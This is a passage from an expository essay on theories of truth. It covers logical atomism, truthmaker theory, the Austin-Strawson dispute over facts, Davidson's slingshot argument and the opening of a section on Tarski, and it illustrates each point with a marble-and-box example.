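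This distinction lets correspondence theorists agree that nobody can define the concept of truth and still hold that the property it picks out is correspondence. Frege asked what we would have to do to decide whether a thought is true, but a theory of the property doesn't have to answer that. Just as people can recognize water without testing for H₂O, Sally can find out that her belief is false by looking in the basket. Asay instead combines a basic concept of truth with a property that has no metaphysical importance.

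This way of avoiding the circle fails if Kim's regress shows that truth isn't a property, but the regress shows this only if we accept Frege's view of judgment. An account of the property can also be circular if we can't say what facts are, or what corresponding to them is, without mentioning truth. Frege thought that "a fact is a true thought". If he was right, a thought that corresponds to a fact corresponds to another true thought, and we still have to say what makes that second thought true.

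## Which parts of reality make thoughts true: from logical atomism to truthmaker theory

If facts were only true thoughts, as Frege held, saying that true thoughts correspond to them would explain nothing. A correspondence theorist therefore needs facts to be parts of the world, and must also say which truths correspond to which facts. The simplest answer is that every truth has its own fact with the same structure. Anne's belief that the marble is in the box has parts that stand for the marble, the box and the relation of being in. The marble, the box and that relation occupy the matching places in the fact.

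But Anne also correctly believes that the marble is not in the basket, that it is in the box or the basket, that every marble in the room is in the box, and that Sally would have found it if nobody had moved it. If each of these truths has its own matching fact, the world contains negative, disjunctive, general and counterfactual facts as well as ordinary ones. And if every part of a truth must match a part of a fact, the world also contains something for "not" and "or" to stand for. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever defended quite so simple a version of the view that truths and facts share a structure.

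### Elementary thoughts

Russell, in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* (1918), and Wittgenstein, in the *Tractatus* (1921), answered that only the simplest truths need matching facts. An elementary thought ascribes a quality to one thing or a relation to several. It is true if a matching atomic fact exists, in which the thing has that quality or the things stand in that relation, and false otherwise. Every other thought is true or false because of the elementary thoughts it contains. The rules are like those Ockham and Buridan used: "not-p" is true if "p" is false, "p and q" is true if both are true, and "p or q" is true if at least one is.

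Suppose, for the sake of an example, that these three thoughts are elementary:

- p: The marble is in the box.
- q: Sally is in the room.
- r: The lid is closed.

Sally is outside, and Anne has put the marble in the box and left the lid open. Now take the compound thought that the marble is in the box, and either Sally is in the room or the lid is not closed:

p and (q or not-r)

A fact matches p, so p is true. No fact matches q or r, so they are false. Since r is false, "not-r" is true, which makes "q or not-r" true. The compound "p and (q or not-r)" is therefore true, because both its halves are. If Anne closes the lid, a fact will match r and "not-r" will be false. If q is still false, the compound will then be false too. Three elementary thoughts can be true or false together in 2³ = 8 ways, and this compound is true in three of them.

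The calculation relied on one fact, the marble's being in the box, and on the absence of two others. That one fact is also enough to make "The marble is in the box or Sally is in the room" true, along with any other "or" thought that has p as one half. Nothing in the world has to match the word "or". Russell warned his audience not to "look about the real world for an object" called "or", and Wittgenstein said his fundamental idea was that logical words do not stand for anything.

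Strictly speaking, this abandons Russell's 1912 definition of truth, because a true compound thought need not correspond to any fact. But the truth of every thought still depends on whether elementary thoughts correspond to facts.

Elementary thoughts match facts by sharing their structure. Wittgenstein held that a sentence is itself a fact, in which words stand in a certain arrangement. A sentence is like a model of a road accident in which one toy stands for the lorry and another for the bus. We show the real lorry as behind the real bus by putting the toy lorry behind the toy bus. The model can be wrong, because we can arrange the toys in a way that the vehicles never were.

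This improves on Russell's account of Othello's belief, which listed loving as another object alongside Desdemona and Cassio. In the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio", the order of the names around the verb represents her as loving him. If we swap the names, the sentence represents him as loving her.

### Where the method strains

Nobody has produced a convincing example of an elementary thought. Wittgenstein required elementary thoughts to be independent of each other, so that the truth of one never rules out another. "The marble is in the box" fails this test because it rules out the marble's being in the basket, and "The marble is red all over" fails because it rules out the marble's being blue all over. Wittgenstein hoped to show that all such conflicts come from hidden logical complexity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013) describes how this plan failed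 for colours. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who revived atomism late in the twentieth century, left it to science to discover what the basic things and qualities are. This is more sensible than trying to identify them by reflection alone, but we then have to accept the theory before we have any examples.

Counterfactual thoughts raise a different problem, because their truth depends on more than whether their parts are true. It is true that if Anne had left the marble alone, Sally would have found it in the basket, and false that she would have found a pearl there. Yet the parts of both thoughts are false, since Anne did not leave the marble alone and Sally found neither a marble nor a pearl. The same problem arises for "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket", which can be true whether or not the marble is there.

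General truths are a problem even without any "if". Suppose there are three marbles in the room and all of them are in the box. For each marble, an atomic fact matches the thought that it is in the box. But those three facts could exist even if there were a fourth marble under the sofa, so they don't guarantee that every marble in the room is in the box. Wittgenstein apparently wanted to treat a general thought as a long series of thoughts about each thing, joined by "and". Russell replied that even a complete list of particular facts leaves out the fact that these are all of them. He concluded that there are general facts too, though he admitted that he didn't know how to analyse them.

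### "There are no hobbits"

Negative truths have caused the most argument. By the atomists' rules, "there are no hobbits" is true if "there are hobbits" is false, and "there are hobbits" is false if no fact matches it. So the thought that there are no hobbits seems to be true without corresponding to anything. This is awkward for anyone who accepted the correspondence theory because they thought every truth is true because of some part of reality.

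Raphael Demos proposed in 1917 that some positive fact always excludes whatever a negative truth denies. Kingfishers are not yellow because they are blue. Similarly, on one reading of Plato, "Theaetetus flies" is false because he is at rest. Russell objected that being blue excludes being yellow only if the two are incompatible, which means that nothing is both. That is another negative truth, which needs another positive fact, and so on. One reply is that the incompatibility of colours is a necessary truth and needs no fact to support it. But then not every truth depends on a matching fact.

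There may also be too few positive facts to account for every negative truth. A liquid can be odourless without having some other quality that keeps it from smelling. The truth that there are no hobbits is even harder to account for, because everything in the world, including every hill, badger and human being, could exist alongside a hobbit.

Russell therefore accepted negative facts, with some reluctance. He recalled that his argument for them at Harvard in 1914 "nearly produced a riot", and he wrote of an "almost unquenchable desire" to avoid them. One reason to avoid them is that there would be endlessly many, since even a single marble has endlessly many ways that it is not. Another is that it is unclear what they are made of. The fact that the marble is in the box contains the marble and the box, but the fact that there are no hobbits can't contain any hobbits. Russell later gave up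 negative facts. Patterson, in *The Logical Structure of Russell's Negative Facts*, argues that they were consistent with the other principles of his atomism. That defends Russell against the charge of contradicting himself, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe in negative facts.

### Truthmakers

A truthmaker is something whose existence makes a truthbearer true. In 1984 Kevin Mulligan, Peter Simons and Barry Smith published an influential paper on what they called truth-makers, and Armstrong developed the idea in books of 1997 and 2004. He held that every truth has at least one truthmaker, a view now called maximalism. In *Truthmaking*, Asay (2023) describes the subject as exploring the idea that what is true depends on what exists.

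Asay asks us to imagine creating a universe and employing two teams of clerks. One team lists everything that exists in it, and the other lists everything that is true of it. To make it true that there are at least seven red pandas, we have to create at least seven red pandas. It is much less obvious what we would have to create to make it true that copper conducts electricity, or that three squared is nine. Truthmaker theorists try to keep the two lists in agreement.

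Truthmaker theorists do not expect truths and truthmakers to match one to one. In Asay's example, an orca called Opal makes it true both that Opal exists and that there are orcas, so one truthmaker can make many truths true. Every other orca also makes it true that there are orcas, so that truth has many truthmakers. Correspondence theorists, by contrast, usually speak of *the* fact that a truth corresponds to.

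Truthmaking also goes in one direction, whereas correspondence seems to go in both. If a map corresponds to a town, the town corresponds to the map. But Opal makes the sentence "Opal exists" true, and the truth of that sentence doesn't make Opal exist. Aristotle noticed this in the *Categories*. A man exists if and only if the statement that he exists is true, but the statement is true because he exists, not the other way round.

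According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory*, the proposition that there are propositions seems to make itself true, since it is a proposition. So a truth can be its own truthmaker in exceptional cases. But the dependence is ordinarily one-way, so truthmaking can't be the same relation as correspondence.

Armstrong, who credited the philosopher Charlie Martin with inspiring his work on truthmakers, used them to test other theories. Phenomenalists believe that only sense impressions exist. When they say that there is an unobserved rock on the far side of the moon, they mean that anyone who went there would have rock-like impressions. Armstrong asks what makes *that* true if nothing exists except the impressions people actually have. Most of us would say that the rock does. Armstrong's question is a good one, and it also applies to someone who defines truth as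 successful prediction and has to say what Sally would have seen if she had looked. But a stubborn phenomenalist can answer that it is simply a fact that visitors would have those impressions. The demand for a truthmaker doesn't rule this answer out, so we need another reason to reject such facts.

### What it takes to make something true

On Armstrong's account, a thing makes a thought true only if it guarantees the thought's truth, meaning that the thing could not exist without the thought being true. Opal guarantees that there are orcas, assuming that she could not have been anything but an orca. She doesn't guarantee that there are sharks, because sharks could die out while she is alive.

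If such a guarantee is also sufficient, there is a surprising result, which Greg Restall derived in 1996:

1. A thing makes a thought true if it could not exist without the thought's being true.
2. "The marble is in the box or it isn't" could not be false, so anything at all makes it true, including an ice floe in the Antarctic.
3. Whatever makes an "or" thought true makes one of its halves true.
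4. The marble is in the box, so nothing makes it true that it isn't.
5. So the ice floe makes it true that the marble is in the box.

The same argument works for any truth and any object, so every object makes every truth true. One way out is to reject step 3. The state of a horse race might guarantee that one of two horses will win without guaranteeing a win for either one. Most truthmaker theorists also reject step 1, and say that a truthmaker must explain the truth or be what the truth is about. They then have to say what "explain" or "about" means, and they disagree.

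Asay thinks a thing makes a claim true if the thing's existence guarantees the claim's truth, because he uses "truthmaking" as a technical term for checking what exists against what is true. He accepts that he therefore makes it true that 7 + 3 = 10, and that his parents exist or existed, since he could not have had different ones. But on this view we can no longer say that truths depend on their truthmakers in the one-way sense that Aristotle noticed, because a guarantee can work in both directions, as when the truth of "Opal exists" guarantees that Opal exists.

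Armstrong also used the requirement that a truthmaker guarantee the truth to argue that there are facts. Suppose the marble is red but might have been blue. Then the marble's existence doesn't guarantee that it is red. Nor does the existence of both the marble and redness, since both could exist if the marble were blue and a bus were red. So there must be something further, the marble's being red. (Armstrong called such things "states of affairs", but he believed only in those that obtain, so they are facts in the usual sense.) Asay compares the marble and redness to a box of Lego bricks, and the fact to the finished model, which has the same parts but exists only if they are properly arranged.

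Mulligan, Simons and Smith proposed a different truthmaker, the marble's own redness. On their view, this is a particular thing that could not have belonged to any other object, even one of exactly the same shade. If it exists, the marble must be red. Truthmaker theory requires only that something make the difference between a red marble and a blue one, so it doesn't by itself show that we need facts.

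### One fact for all the negative truths

Maximalists still owe us a truthmaker for "There are no hobbits". Armstrong's answer was a special kind of general fact, which he called a totality fact. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Armstrong held that these five countries together stand in a relation, which we can call T, to the property of being a permanent member:

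T (the five countries, being a permanent member)

The relation holds between some things and a property when those things are all the things that have the property. If there is a fact that it holds between these five countries and the property of being a permanent member, there can't be a sixth permanent member. That fact therefore makes it true that these five are all the permanent members, and also that Brazil is not one, that Japan is not one, and so on.

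On Armstrong's view, all the ordinary facts, such as the marble's being in the box, together stand in T to the property of being an ordinary fact. This biggest totality fact guarantees that there are no other ordinary facts. Since none of the ordinary facts has a hobbit in it, the totality fact also guarantees that there are no hobbits. It rules out unicorns and marbles in the basket in the same way, so Armstrong could replace Russell's endless negative facts with this one fact.

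Critics have objected that the totality fact is itself a negative fact, because it is the fact that there are *no more* facts. Armstrong agreed that it involves negation, and didn't think we could describe the world without it. He reduced the number of negative facts to one, which helps with the worry that there are too many of them but doesn't answer the objection that no part of reality can be negative.

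Martin objected that different absences make different things true. We would naturally say that "There is no oil in this engine" and "There are no dodos" are true because of how things are in different places. Armstrong can accept that a mechanic checks only the engine, since how we find out that a claim is true is separate from what makes it true. It still seems strange that the absence of oil from an engine should require a fact about the whole universe.

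The totality fact also threatens a regress. It is itself a fact, so it seems that the ordinary facts were not all the facts. We then need a bigger totality fact that includes the first one, another that includes that, and so on. Armstrong was untroubled, because the first totality fact guarantees all the later ones, and he thought that anything guaranteed in this way is "no addition of being". But each later fact is surely an additional thing, even if the earlier facts couldn't exist without it.

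### Truths without truthmakers

Two arguments against maximalism don't depend on what we think of totality facts. The first is that it seems possible for nothing to have existed. It would then have been true that nothing exists, but there would have been nothing to make it true. The second uses the sentence "This sentence has no truthmaker", which Peter Milne discussed in 2005. If it had a truthmaker, it would be true, and so it would have none. It therefore has no truthmaker, which means it is true without one. Some maximalists compare this to the paradox of "This sentence is false", which has no generally accepted solution. The comparison is imperfect because Milne's sentence leads to a contradiction only if we assume maximalism.

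Mulligan, Simons and Smith had never been maximalists. They thought that a negative sentence can be true simply because the corresponding positive sentence has no truthmaker. For example, "There are no hobbits" is true because nothing makes "There are hobbits" true. This returns to Wittgenstein's version of atomism, in which the rules for "not", "and" and "or" settle which other thoughts are true once we know which elementary thoughts have truthmakers.

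Trenton Merricks thinks that this position is unstable. He agrees that a truthmaker must be what the truth is about. "There are no hobbits" is not about hobbits, since there are none, and he finds it artificial to say that it is about the universe and its property of containing no hobbits, so he concludes that it has no truthmaker. But truthmakers attracted people because of the intuition that every truth depends on something that exists, and Merricks denies that we have an equally strong intuition that all truths except negative ones do. He thinks that if some truths don't need truthmakers, we have lost our reason for demanding them for any truth.

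This doesn't seem right. We can have a reason to treat the two cases differently, because someone who says there are orcas says that something exists, while someone who says there are no hobbits says that something doesn't. It would be odd to demand that both claims be true because of what exists.

Mark Jago raises a related difficulty. "Anne knows that there are no hobbits" looks like a positive truth about Anne. But nobody can know what is false, so whatever makes it true must guarantee that there are no hobbits. If we accept such a truthmaker, we have accepted the kind we were trying to avoid. If we can do without one here, Jago argues, maximalists can use the same method for negative truths. One possible reply is that Anne's knowing this depends partly on her state of mind and partly on there being no hobbits, and only the first part needs a truthmaker. In *Truthmaker Maximalism and the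 Scope of Truthmaking*, Asay (2020) also defends the view that some truths have no truthmakers, but doesn't try to say exactly which. In the later book, Asay reports that truthmaker theorists agree on little, even about the foundations of their subject.

### Lewis's weaker claim

David Lewis, who elsewhere advised philosophers to forget the correspondence theory, thought the demand for truthmakers takes a sound idea too far. He believed that if two things are completely separate, either can exist with or without the other. A truthmaker for "There are no hobbits" would break this rule, because it would be separate from any hobbit but couldn't exist alongside one. Facts break it too, because the fact that the marble is red can't exist without the marble, though Lewis counted the two as separate.

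Lewis proposed instead that truth depends on what things there are and how they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his claim by comparing possible worlds, or complete ways that everything might have been. If a proposition is true in one world and not in another, then either something exists in only one of them, or some things have basic properties or relations in only one of them. For example, a world with hobbits contains things that ours does not, while a world in which the marble is blue may contain exactly the same things as ours, except that one is a different colour. John Bigelow had earlier made a stronger claim that mentioned only what exists, so he needed an extra entity, such as the marble's being red, to distinguish our world from the one with the blue marble.

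On Lewis's view, "There are no hobbits" is true because there are no hobbits. Martin objected that this explains nothing. Lewis replied that "There is a cat" is likewise true because there is a cat, and he called this "No explanation at all, and none the worse for that".

Lewis's claim still poses a problem for phenomenalists. If two worlds contain exactly the same sense impressions and nothing else, it can't be true in only one of them that visitors to the moon would see a rock. But the claim leaves out the one-way dependence of truth on things. Any difference in what is true comes with a difference in things, and vice versa, so the claim alone doesn't establish which depends on which.

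Some philosophers think the word "because" can supply the missing direction. Anne's belief is true because the marble is in the box, not the other way around. Wolfgang Künne compares this to "He is your first cousin because he is a child of your aunt", which explains what it is to be a first cousin without introducing a special cousin-making relation between a person and a fact.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that such sentences don't specify what has to exist for the marble to be in the box. That is true, but they weren't meant to. If we only want to say that Anne's belief depends on the marble's position and not the reverse, "because" seems to be enough, and we don't have to decide whether facts exist.

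### Why truthmaking does not define truth

A maximalist can accept this principle:

x is true if and only if something makes x true.

The principle that a thought is true if and only if something makes it true can't define truth, although it has the form of a definition and closely resembles the general correspondence claim. To make a thought true is, in some sense, to bring it about that the thought is *true*, so the principle uses the notion it would have to define. Similarly, it may be correct that a room is warm if and only if something makes it warm, but nobody could learn from this what warmth is. The usual accounts of truthmaking don't remove the circularity, because they say that a truthmaker guarantees or explains the truth of a thought. This charge of circularity is easier to establish than Frege's, since it doesn't require the concept of truth to be part of every thought.

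The phrase "makes true" can also mislead because it has two senses. If someone asks what makes Anne's belief true, we can name a truthmaker, "the marble's being in the box", or we can say what the belief's being true consists in, "its correspondence to a fact", just as we say that divisibility by two makes a number even. Coherence theorists can give an answer of the second kind too, by saying that what makes a belief true is its coherence with other beliefs. So the fact that something makes every true belief true is not evidence for correspondence until we know which sense is meant. Armstrong did seem to think that the truth of an elementary proposition consists in its correspondence to an atomic fact, but that claim is not part of the principle that every truth has a truthmaker.

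We could remove the circle by leaving out the word "true". The demand for truthmakers then becomes the pattern "if p, there must be something whose existence guarantees that p". For example, if the marble is in the box, there must be something whose existence guarantees that it is there. This seems to be what truthmaker theorists cared about all along, as several philosophers quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have argued. But it is now a claim about marbles and whatever else exists, and it would make sense even if nobody had ever had a thought. A deflationist can accept it and agree that Anne's belief has a truthmaker, while denying that the belief's truth consists in having one.

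## Whether there are facts to correspond to: Austin, Strawson and Davidson, 1950 to 1969

Russell and Wittgenstein thought that an elementary truth matches a fact by sharing its structure. In his 1950 paper *Truth*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin defended a version of correspondence that did not require shared structure. He thought it could "hardly be wrong" to say that a true statement corresponds to the facts, but he believed philosophers had misunderstood both "corresponds" and "facts". P. F. Strawson replied in the same year that facts are not things in the world.

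### Two sets of conventions

Austin's truthbearers are statements. Someone makes a statement by using a sentence on a particular occasion to talk about a particular situation. If Anne and Sally each say "It is mine", they use the same sentence to make two statements, one of which may be true and the other false.

Austin held that two kinds of convention connect words with the world. Descriptive conventions tie a sentence to a type of situation. They tie "The marble is in the box" to the type in which a marble is inside a box, which has occurred in many places. Demonstrative conventions tie a statement to one particular situation. When Anne says "The marble is in the box", the present tense, the word "the" and perhaps a pointing finger tie her statement to how things are with that marble at that moment. Austin's definition combines the two:

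A statement is true if and only if the particular situation it refers to is of the type that its sentence describes.

Austin noted that road signs do the two jobs separately. The picture on the sign describes a type of situation, such as a sharp bend, while the position of the post shows which stretch of road it is about. If someone moves the post to a straight road, the sign becomes wrong although the picture hasn't changed. In speech the same words often do both jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin* adds that the two sets of conventions need not work independently. For example, the word "marble" describes something, but it also helps Anne's listeners work out which thing in the room she means.

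By "of the type", Austin meant sufficiently like the standard cases. Suppose the marble is stuck under the lid with half of it showing. How much this resembles an ordinary case of a marble in a box doesn't depend on us, but whether that is enough to count as "in the box" is partly a matter of convention.

If Sally says "The marble is in the basket", her statement refers to the marble's present situation, just as Anne's does, but that situation is not of the type her sentence describes. Austin said that a false statement "mis-corresponds" with a fact. This resembles Russell's 1918 view that a false belief disagrees with some fact, but Austin specified that the fact must be the situation the statement refers to. Anne's true statement therefore doesn't mis-correspond with facts about Charles I.

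That answer requires every statement to refer to a particular situation, and many do not, such as Austin's own example, "All mules are sterile". Austin left general and hypothetical statements aside because he thought they raised problems about meaning more than about truth, though he admitted some uneasiness about the hypothetical ones. To cover both kinds, we would have to add rules like those of the atomists, or say that such statements refer to the world as a whole.

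Austin's definition is also about speech, but Sally can believe that the marble is in the basket without putting it into words. Austin explained a true belief as a belief in something true, but that doesn't explain how Sally's wordless belief is about that marble, and conventions for using words can't explain it either.

### Why a true statement need not mirror a fact

Austin thought that we are completely free to choose which words go with which type of situation. Suppose people agree to say "nuts" when the marble is in the box. "Nuts" would then be true in the same circumstances as "The marble is in the box", although no part of it stands for the marble, the box or the relation between them. So a statement doesn't need to share the structure of a situation to be true. Ulatowski, in *Is Correspondence Truth One or Many?*, calls this "correspondence as correlation", to distinguish it from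 the "congruence" that Russell and Moore believed in.

According to Austin, philosophers who expect each true statement to have its own matching fact are reading features of language back into the world. They posit a "linguistic Doppelgänger" for every statement, including negative and general ones.

Austin thought that structure makes a language more useful, but does not make the statements people make in it any truer. A language made of separable words is easier to learn and to adapt to new situations. A traveller who has only memorised whole sentences from a phrase book may be unable to say that he is holding his aunt's pen if the book has no sentence for it.

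Critics think this concession causes trouble for Austin. Suppose a child knows the names of 100 small objects and 100 places to put them, and ten words such as "in" and "under". With these 210 words, the child can understand 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 sentences like "The marble is in the box", without being taught a separate convention for each. Davidson, in *Truth and Meaning*, reports the widely accepted argument that we can't explain how anyone learns a language unless the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this point to Austin, who seems to avoid strange facts only by neglecting how systematically a statement's truth depends on its parts.

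Austin could reply that conventions about single words generate the conventions about whole sentences. His definition doesn't require us to learn the sentence conventions one at a time. This wouldn't mean that a sentence mirrors the situation, since its words might determine a type of situation without resembling it. But Austin didn't explain how words do this, and once we have an explanation, we may not need situations. If "the marble" stands for the marble, and "is in the box" applies to it, that seems to be enough to make the statement that the marble is in the box true.

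### Strawson: facts are what true statements state

Strawson thought it was a mistake to look for anything in the world that a whole statement corresponds to. Anne's statement that the marble is in the box is about a marble and a box, which are both in the world. She can drop the marble or break the box, but she can't drop or break the fact that the marble is in the box. People state, learn and forget facts. Strawson concluded that facts are what true statements state, not what they are about.

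If Strawson was right, correspondence to a fact explains nothing. To say which fact Anne's true statement corresponds to, we have to repeat her words and say that it is the fact that the marble is in the box. Since we can't identify the fact any other way, it is no surprise that the statement fits it. "They were made for each other," Strawson wrote of statements and facts. W. V. Quine later made the same charge, that facts are "projected from true sentences for the sake of correspondence". Explaining a statement's truth by its match with a fact would then be like explaining the shape of your body by its match with your shadow.

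Strawson didn't deny that whether Anne is right depends on the marble. According to Lionel Shapiro, Strawson thought the real task was to explain "the fact-stating type of discourse" rather than to analyse truth. This meant explaining how speakers manage to say how things are, truly or falsely.

Austin's definition mentions situations rather than facts. Strawson suspected that this was only a change of word, but situations differ from facts in a way that helps Austin. Sally's false statement refers to a situation too, and that situation can't be a fact her statement states, because her statement states no fact. We can tell which situation she is talking about from when and where she speaks, before we know whether she is right, so a situation isn't just something we derive from a true statement.

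Austin and Strawson also disagreed about what we do when we call a statement true. Strawson held that we endorse the statement without saying anything further about it. In Austin's example, Mr Q puts up a notice saying that Mr W is a burglar. One court tries Q for libel and finds that his statement was true. Another court then tries W for burglary. Even if both courts hear the same evidence and reach matching verdicts, they have decided different questions, and only the first was about Q's statement. The example shows that "true" can describe a statement, but it doesn't show that calling a statement true means saying that it corresponds to the facts.

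### Austin's defence of facts

Austin answered Strawson in "Unfair to Facts", a paper he read in 1954 that appeared in 1961, after his death. Strawson had said that the condition of a cat, which he equated with the fact that the cat has mange, makes the statement that the cat has mange true, and that this fact is not something in the world. Austin thought the cat's mangy condition was obviously in the world. He also thought it good English to call that condition a fact, just as we can call the collapse of the Germans both an event and a fact. In Austin's view, Strawson went wrong by moving from "The condition of the cat is a fact" to "The condition of the cat is the fact that the cat has mange", which Austin considered nonsense.

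Austin supported this with the history of the word "fact". In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, a "fact" was a deed, often a crime, and the word then came to mean anything that had really happened. The phrase "the fact that" arrived later, as a grammatical convenience. So people were using "fact" for things in the world long before they attached "that" clauses to it. This is evidence against Strawson's claim that "fact" always calls for such a clause, but it can't settle what philosophers' facts are. The word might have acquired a new use along with the new grammar, and Strawson's objection would apply to that use.

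Austin has a better argument about the slogan that facts are what true statements state. He compares it to "Births are what birth certificates, when accurate, certify", which nobody takes as a reason to think that births are not real events. He also describes a signalling game in which targets of various kinds pop up in an opening and players wave a different coloured flag for each kind. We can say that targets are what correct signals signal, perhaps even by definition, but the targets are still in the world and distinct from the flags. In the same way, facts can be what true statements state and still be in the world.

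We can see a target when nobody is waving a flag, so the comparison works only if we can also come across facts without relying on true statements. Strawson had said that we see and hear objects and events, but not facts. Austin replied that surely we can witness facts. Gerald Vision's book *Veritas* (2004) also defended facts and, like Austin, didn't require true statements to share a structure with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which refers readers to both Austin and Vision on this subject, argues that seeing that the cat is on the mat is different from seeing the cat, the mat or both. Some object that many facts can't be seen, and the encyclopedia replies that many objects can't be seen either.

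Suppose the box is made of glass, and from where Sally stands she can't tell whether the marble is inside it or behind it. She sees the marble and the box, but she doesn't see that the marble is in the box. When she steps to one side, she does. One might say that she now sees a fact as well as the two objects.

But we also say that someone sees that an argument is invalid, or sees from an empty coat hook that Anne has gone home, and in neither case is there a visible fact. Perhaps Sally sees only the marble and the box, from a better angle, and so can know how they are arranged. Longworth (2014), in *Surveying the Facts*, observes that although it seems obvious that seeing a cat on a mat can let us know it is there, this conflicts with a combination of other claims that philosophers have found plausible. So the glass box doesn't prove that facts are visible, but it does suggest that Sally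 is looking at the arrangement of the marble and the box as much as at the objects themselves, and Austin's theory doesn't seem to need more than that.

### Davidson's argument that there is only one fact

In "True to the Facts" (1969), Donald Davidson attacks facts in a different way. He supposes that they exist and asks which of them a true statement corresponds to. The statement that Naples is farther north than Red Bluff, a town in California, corresponds to the fact that Naples is farther north than Red Bluff. It seems to correspond equally well to the fact that Red Bluff is farther south than Naples. And since Naples is the largest Italian city within thirty miles of the island of Ischia, the statement also seems to correspond to the fact that Red Bluff is farther south than the largest Italian city within thirty miles of Ischia. Davidson argues that these two kinds of seemingly harmless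 change can take us from any fact to any other.

The argument needs two principles:

- **Equivalence:** if two sentences are logically equivalent, we can replace one with the other after the words "the fact that".
- **Substitution:** if two expressions refer to the same thing, we can replace one with the other in a sentence that follows "the fact that".

It also uses an odd description, "the person who is Sally and is such that the marble is in the box". If the marble is in the box, this picks out Sally. If the marble is anywhere else, it picks out nobody. (Davidson used the philosopher Diogenes, but any name that stands for someone will do.) The argument then runs:

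1. Anne's statement corresponds to the fact that the marble is in the box.
2. So it corresponds to the fact that the person who is Sally and is such that the marble is in the box is the person who is Sally.
3. So it corresponds to the fact that the person who is Sally and is such that Charles I died on the scaffold is the person who is Sally.
4. So it corresponds to the fact that Charles I died on the scaffold.

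Line 2 follows from line 1 by Equivalence, because the long sentence about Sally is true if and only if the marble is in the box. Line 3 follows by Substitution, because the marble is in the box and Charles I died on the scaffold, so both descriptions pick out Sally. Line 4 follows by Equivalence again, because the sentence about Sally in line 3 is true if and only if Charles I died on the scaffold.

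We could have used any other truth in place of the one about Charles I. So if Anne's statement corresponds to any fact, it corresponds to every fact, and so does every other true statement. According to Young's *The Slingshot Argument and the Correspondence Theory of Truth*, the conclusion is that all true sentences correspond to the same "Great Fact". Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel had published arguments of this kind in the 1940s. Philosophers call them slingshots because they are short arguments meant to defeat big theories.

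If there were only one fact for truths to correspond to, true statements would still differ from false ones like Sally's, which correspond to nothing, but correspondence would no longer explain the difference. Charles Travis's *As a Matter of Fact* offers a comparison. Being older than Methuselah is a relation, but only ever to one person, so to say that someone is older than Methuselah is just to say that they have passed a certain age. In the same way, "corresponds to the fact" would just mean "is true".

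### Where the argument fails

Most critics reject one of the two principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Equivalence say that logical equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for two sentences to state the same fact. "The marble is in the box" is logically equivalent to "The marble is in the box, and Sally is either asleep or not asleep". The longer sentence is partly about Sally, so anyone who thinks facts are made of the things they concern will say it states a different fact. Equivalence would also make every truth of logic state the same fact, since all truths of logic are logically equivalent.

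Critics of Substitution point out that the argument uses descriptions, which do not behave like names. Cicero was also called Tully, and the fact that Cicero was an orator is plausibly the same as the fact that Tully was an orator. But on Russell's analysis, a sentence about "the largest Italian city within thirty miles of Ischia" means that exactly one city fits the description and that whatever city fits it has a certain property. The fact it states involves sizes and distances from Ischia, not Naples in particular, so substituting another description that happens to fit Naples gives a different fact.

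The two criticisms support each other. Suppose the odd description in line 2 works like a name and contributes only Sally herself. Then the fact in line 2 is just that Sally is Sally. It is hard to believe that this is the fact that the marble is in the box, so we can't get from line 1 to line 2. Suppose instead that the description also contributes its condition about the marble. Line 3 replaces that condition with one about Charles I, so the fact in line 3 is different, and we can't get there from line 2. The argument looks convincing only if we think of descriptions one way for the first step and another way for the next.

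Stephen Neale's *Facing Facts* (2001) similarly concludes that slingshot arguments prove only that some combinations of views about facts and descriptions imply that there is at most one fact. Anyone who believes in many facts therefore has to avoid those combinations.

### When two facts are the same

Someone who rejects Equivalence may still want to say that Naples's being north of Red Bluff and Red Bluff's being south of Naples are the same fact. They then need a rule that allows this change of wording but not the change from line 1 to line 2. If the rule is too loose, all facts turn out to be the same fact. If it is so strict that any difference in meaning makes a different fact, Strawson can say again that facts are only the shadows of sentences.

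A natural rule is that facts are the same when they contain the same things, with the same properties and relations, in the same arrangement. This rule distinguishes the marble's being in the box from the death of Charles I, and it makes Cicero's being an orator the same fact as Tully's. For Naples and Red Bluff, we have to add that "north of" and "south of" express the same relation in opposite directions. We also need to know when properties are the same. If being water and being H₂O are one property, a glass's containing water is the same fact as its containing H₂O, although the sentences stating it differ in meaning. If Armstrong is right that science discovers what properties there are, we could settle such cases without looking at sentences, which Strawson thought we couldn't do.

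Austin needs less than this. "The marble is in the box" and "The lid is open" can refer to a single situation, and both are true if that situation is of the type each sentence describes. Even if every statement referred to the whole world, Anne's statement would be true and Sally's false, because the world is of the type Anne's statement describes and not of the type Sally's describes. But then only the types would distinguish one truth from another, and saying that the world is of the type in which the marble is in the box seems to add very little to saying that the marble is in the box.

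The rule about things and properties has a drawback for believers in facts. To apply it to a statement, we have to know which things its words stand for and which properties they express, and once we know that, we may be able to say when the statement is true without mentioning a fact. In 1969 Davidson still thought that truth involved a kind of correspondence, but he replaced facts with satisfaction, the relation between a predicate and the things it applies to. He later called it a mistake to describe this as correspondence. Carlos Enrique Caorsi reports that Davidson's real objection, in lectures published in 1990, was that correspondence theories provide no entities for truthbearers to correspond to.

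## Correspondence without facts: Tarski and Field, 1933 to 1973

Davidson took the notion of satisfaction from Alfred Tarski, a Polish logician who published a definition of truth in 1933. Tarski defined truth for sentences, which he chose as truthbearers mainly for convenience, and only for one language at a time. He required a definition to imply an instance of the equivalence schema for every sentence of the language, such as:

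"The marble is in the box" is true if and only if the marble is in the box.

This is Tarski's adequacy condition, which philosophers call Convention T. Any definition that meets it applies to all the true sentences of the language and to no others. The condition is only a test, so we still need a definition that passes it. If a language had just a few sentences, we could list an instance for each. But any language with a word for "or" has infinitely many sentences, because we can always use it to join two sentences into a longer one. Tarski showed how to get all the instances from a few clauses.

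### A definition for a small language

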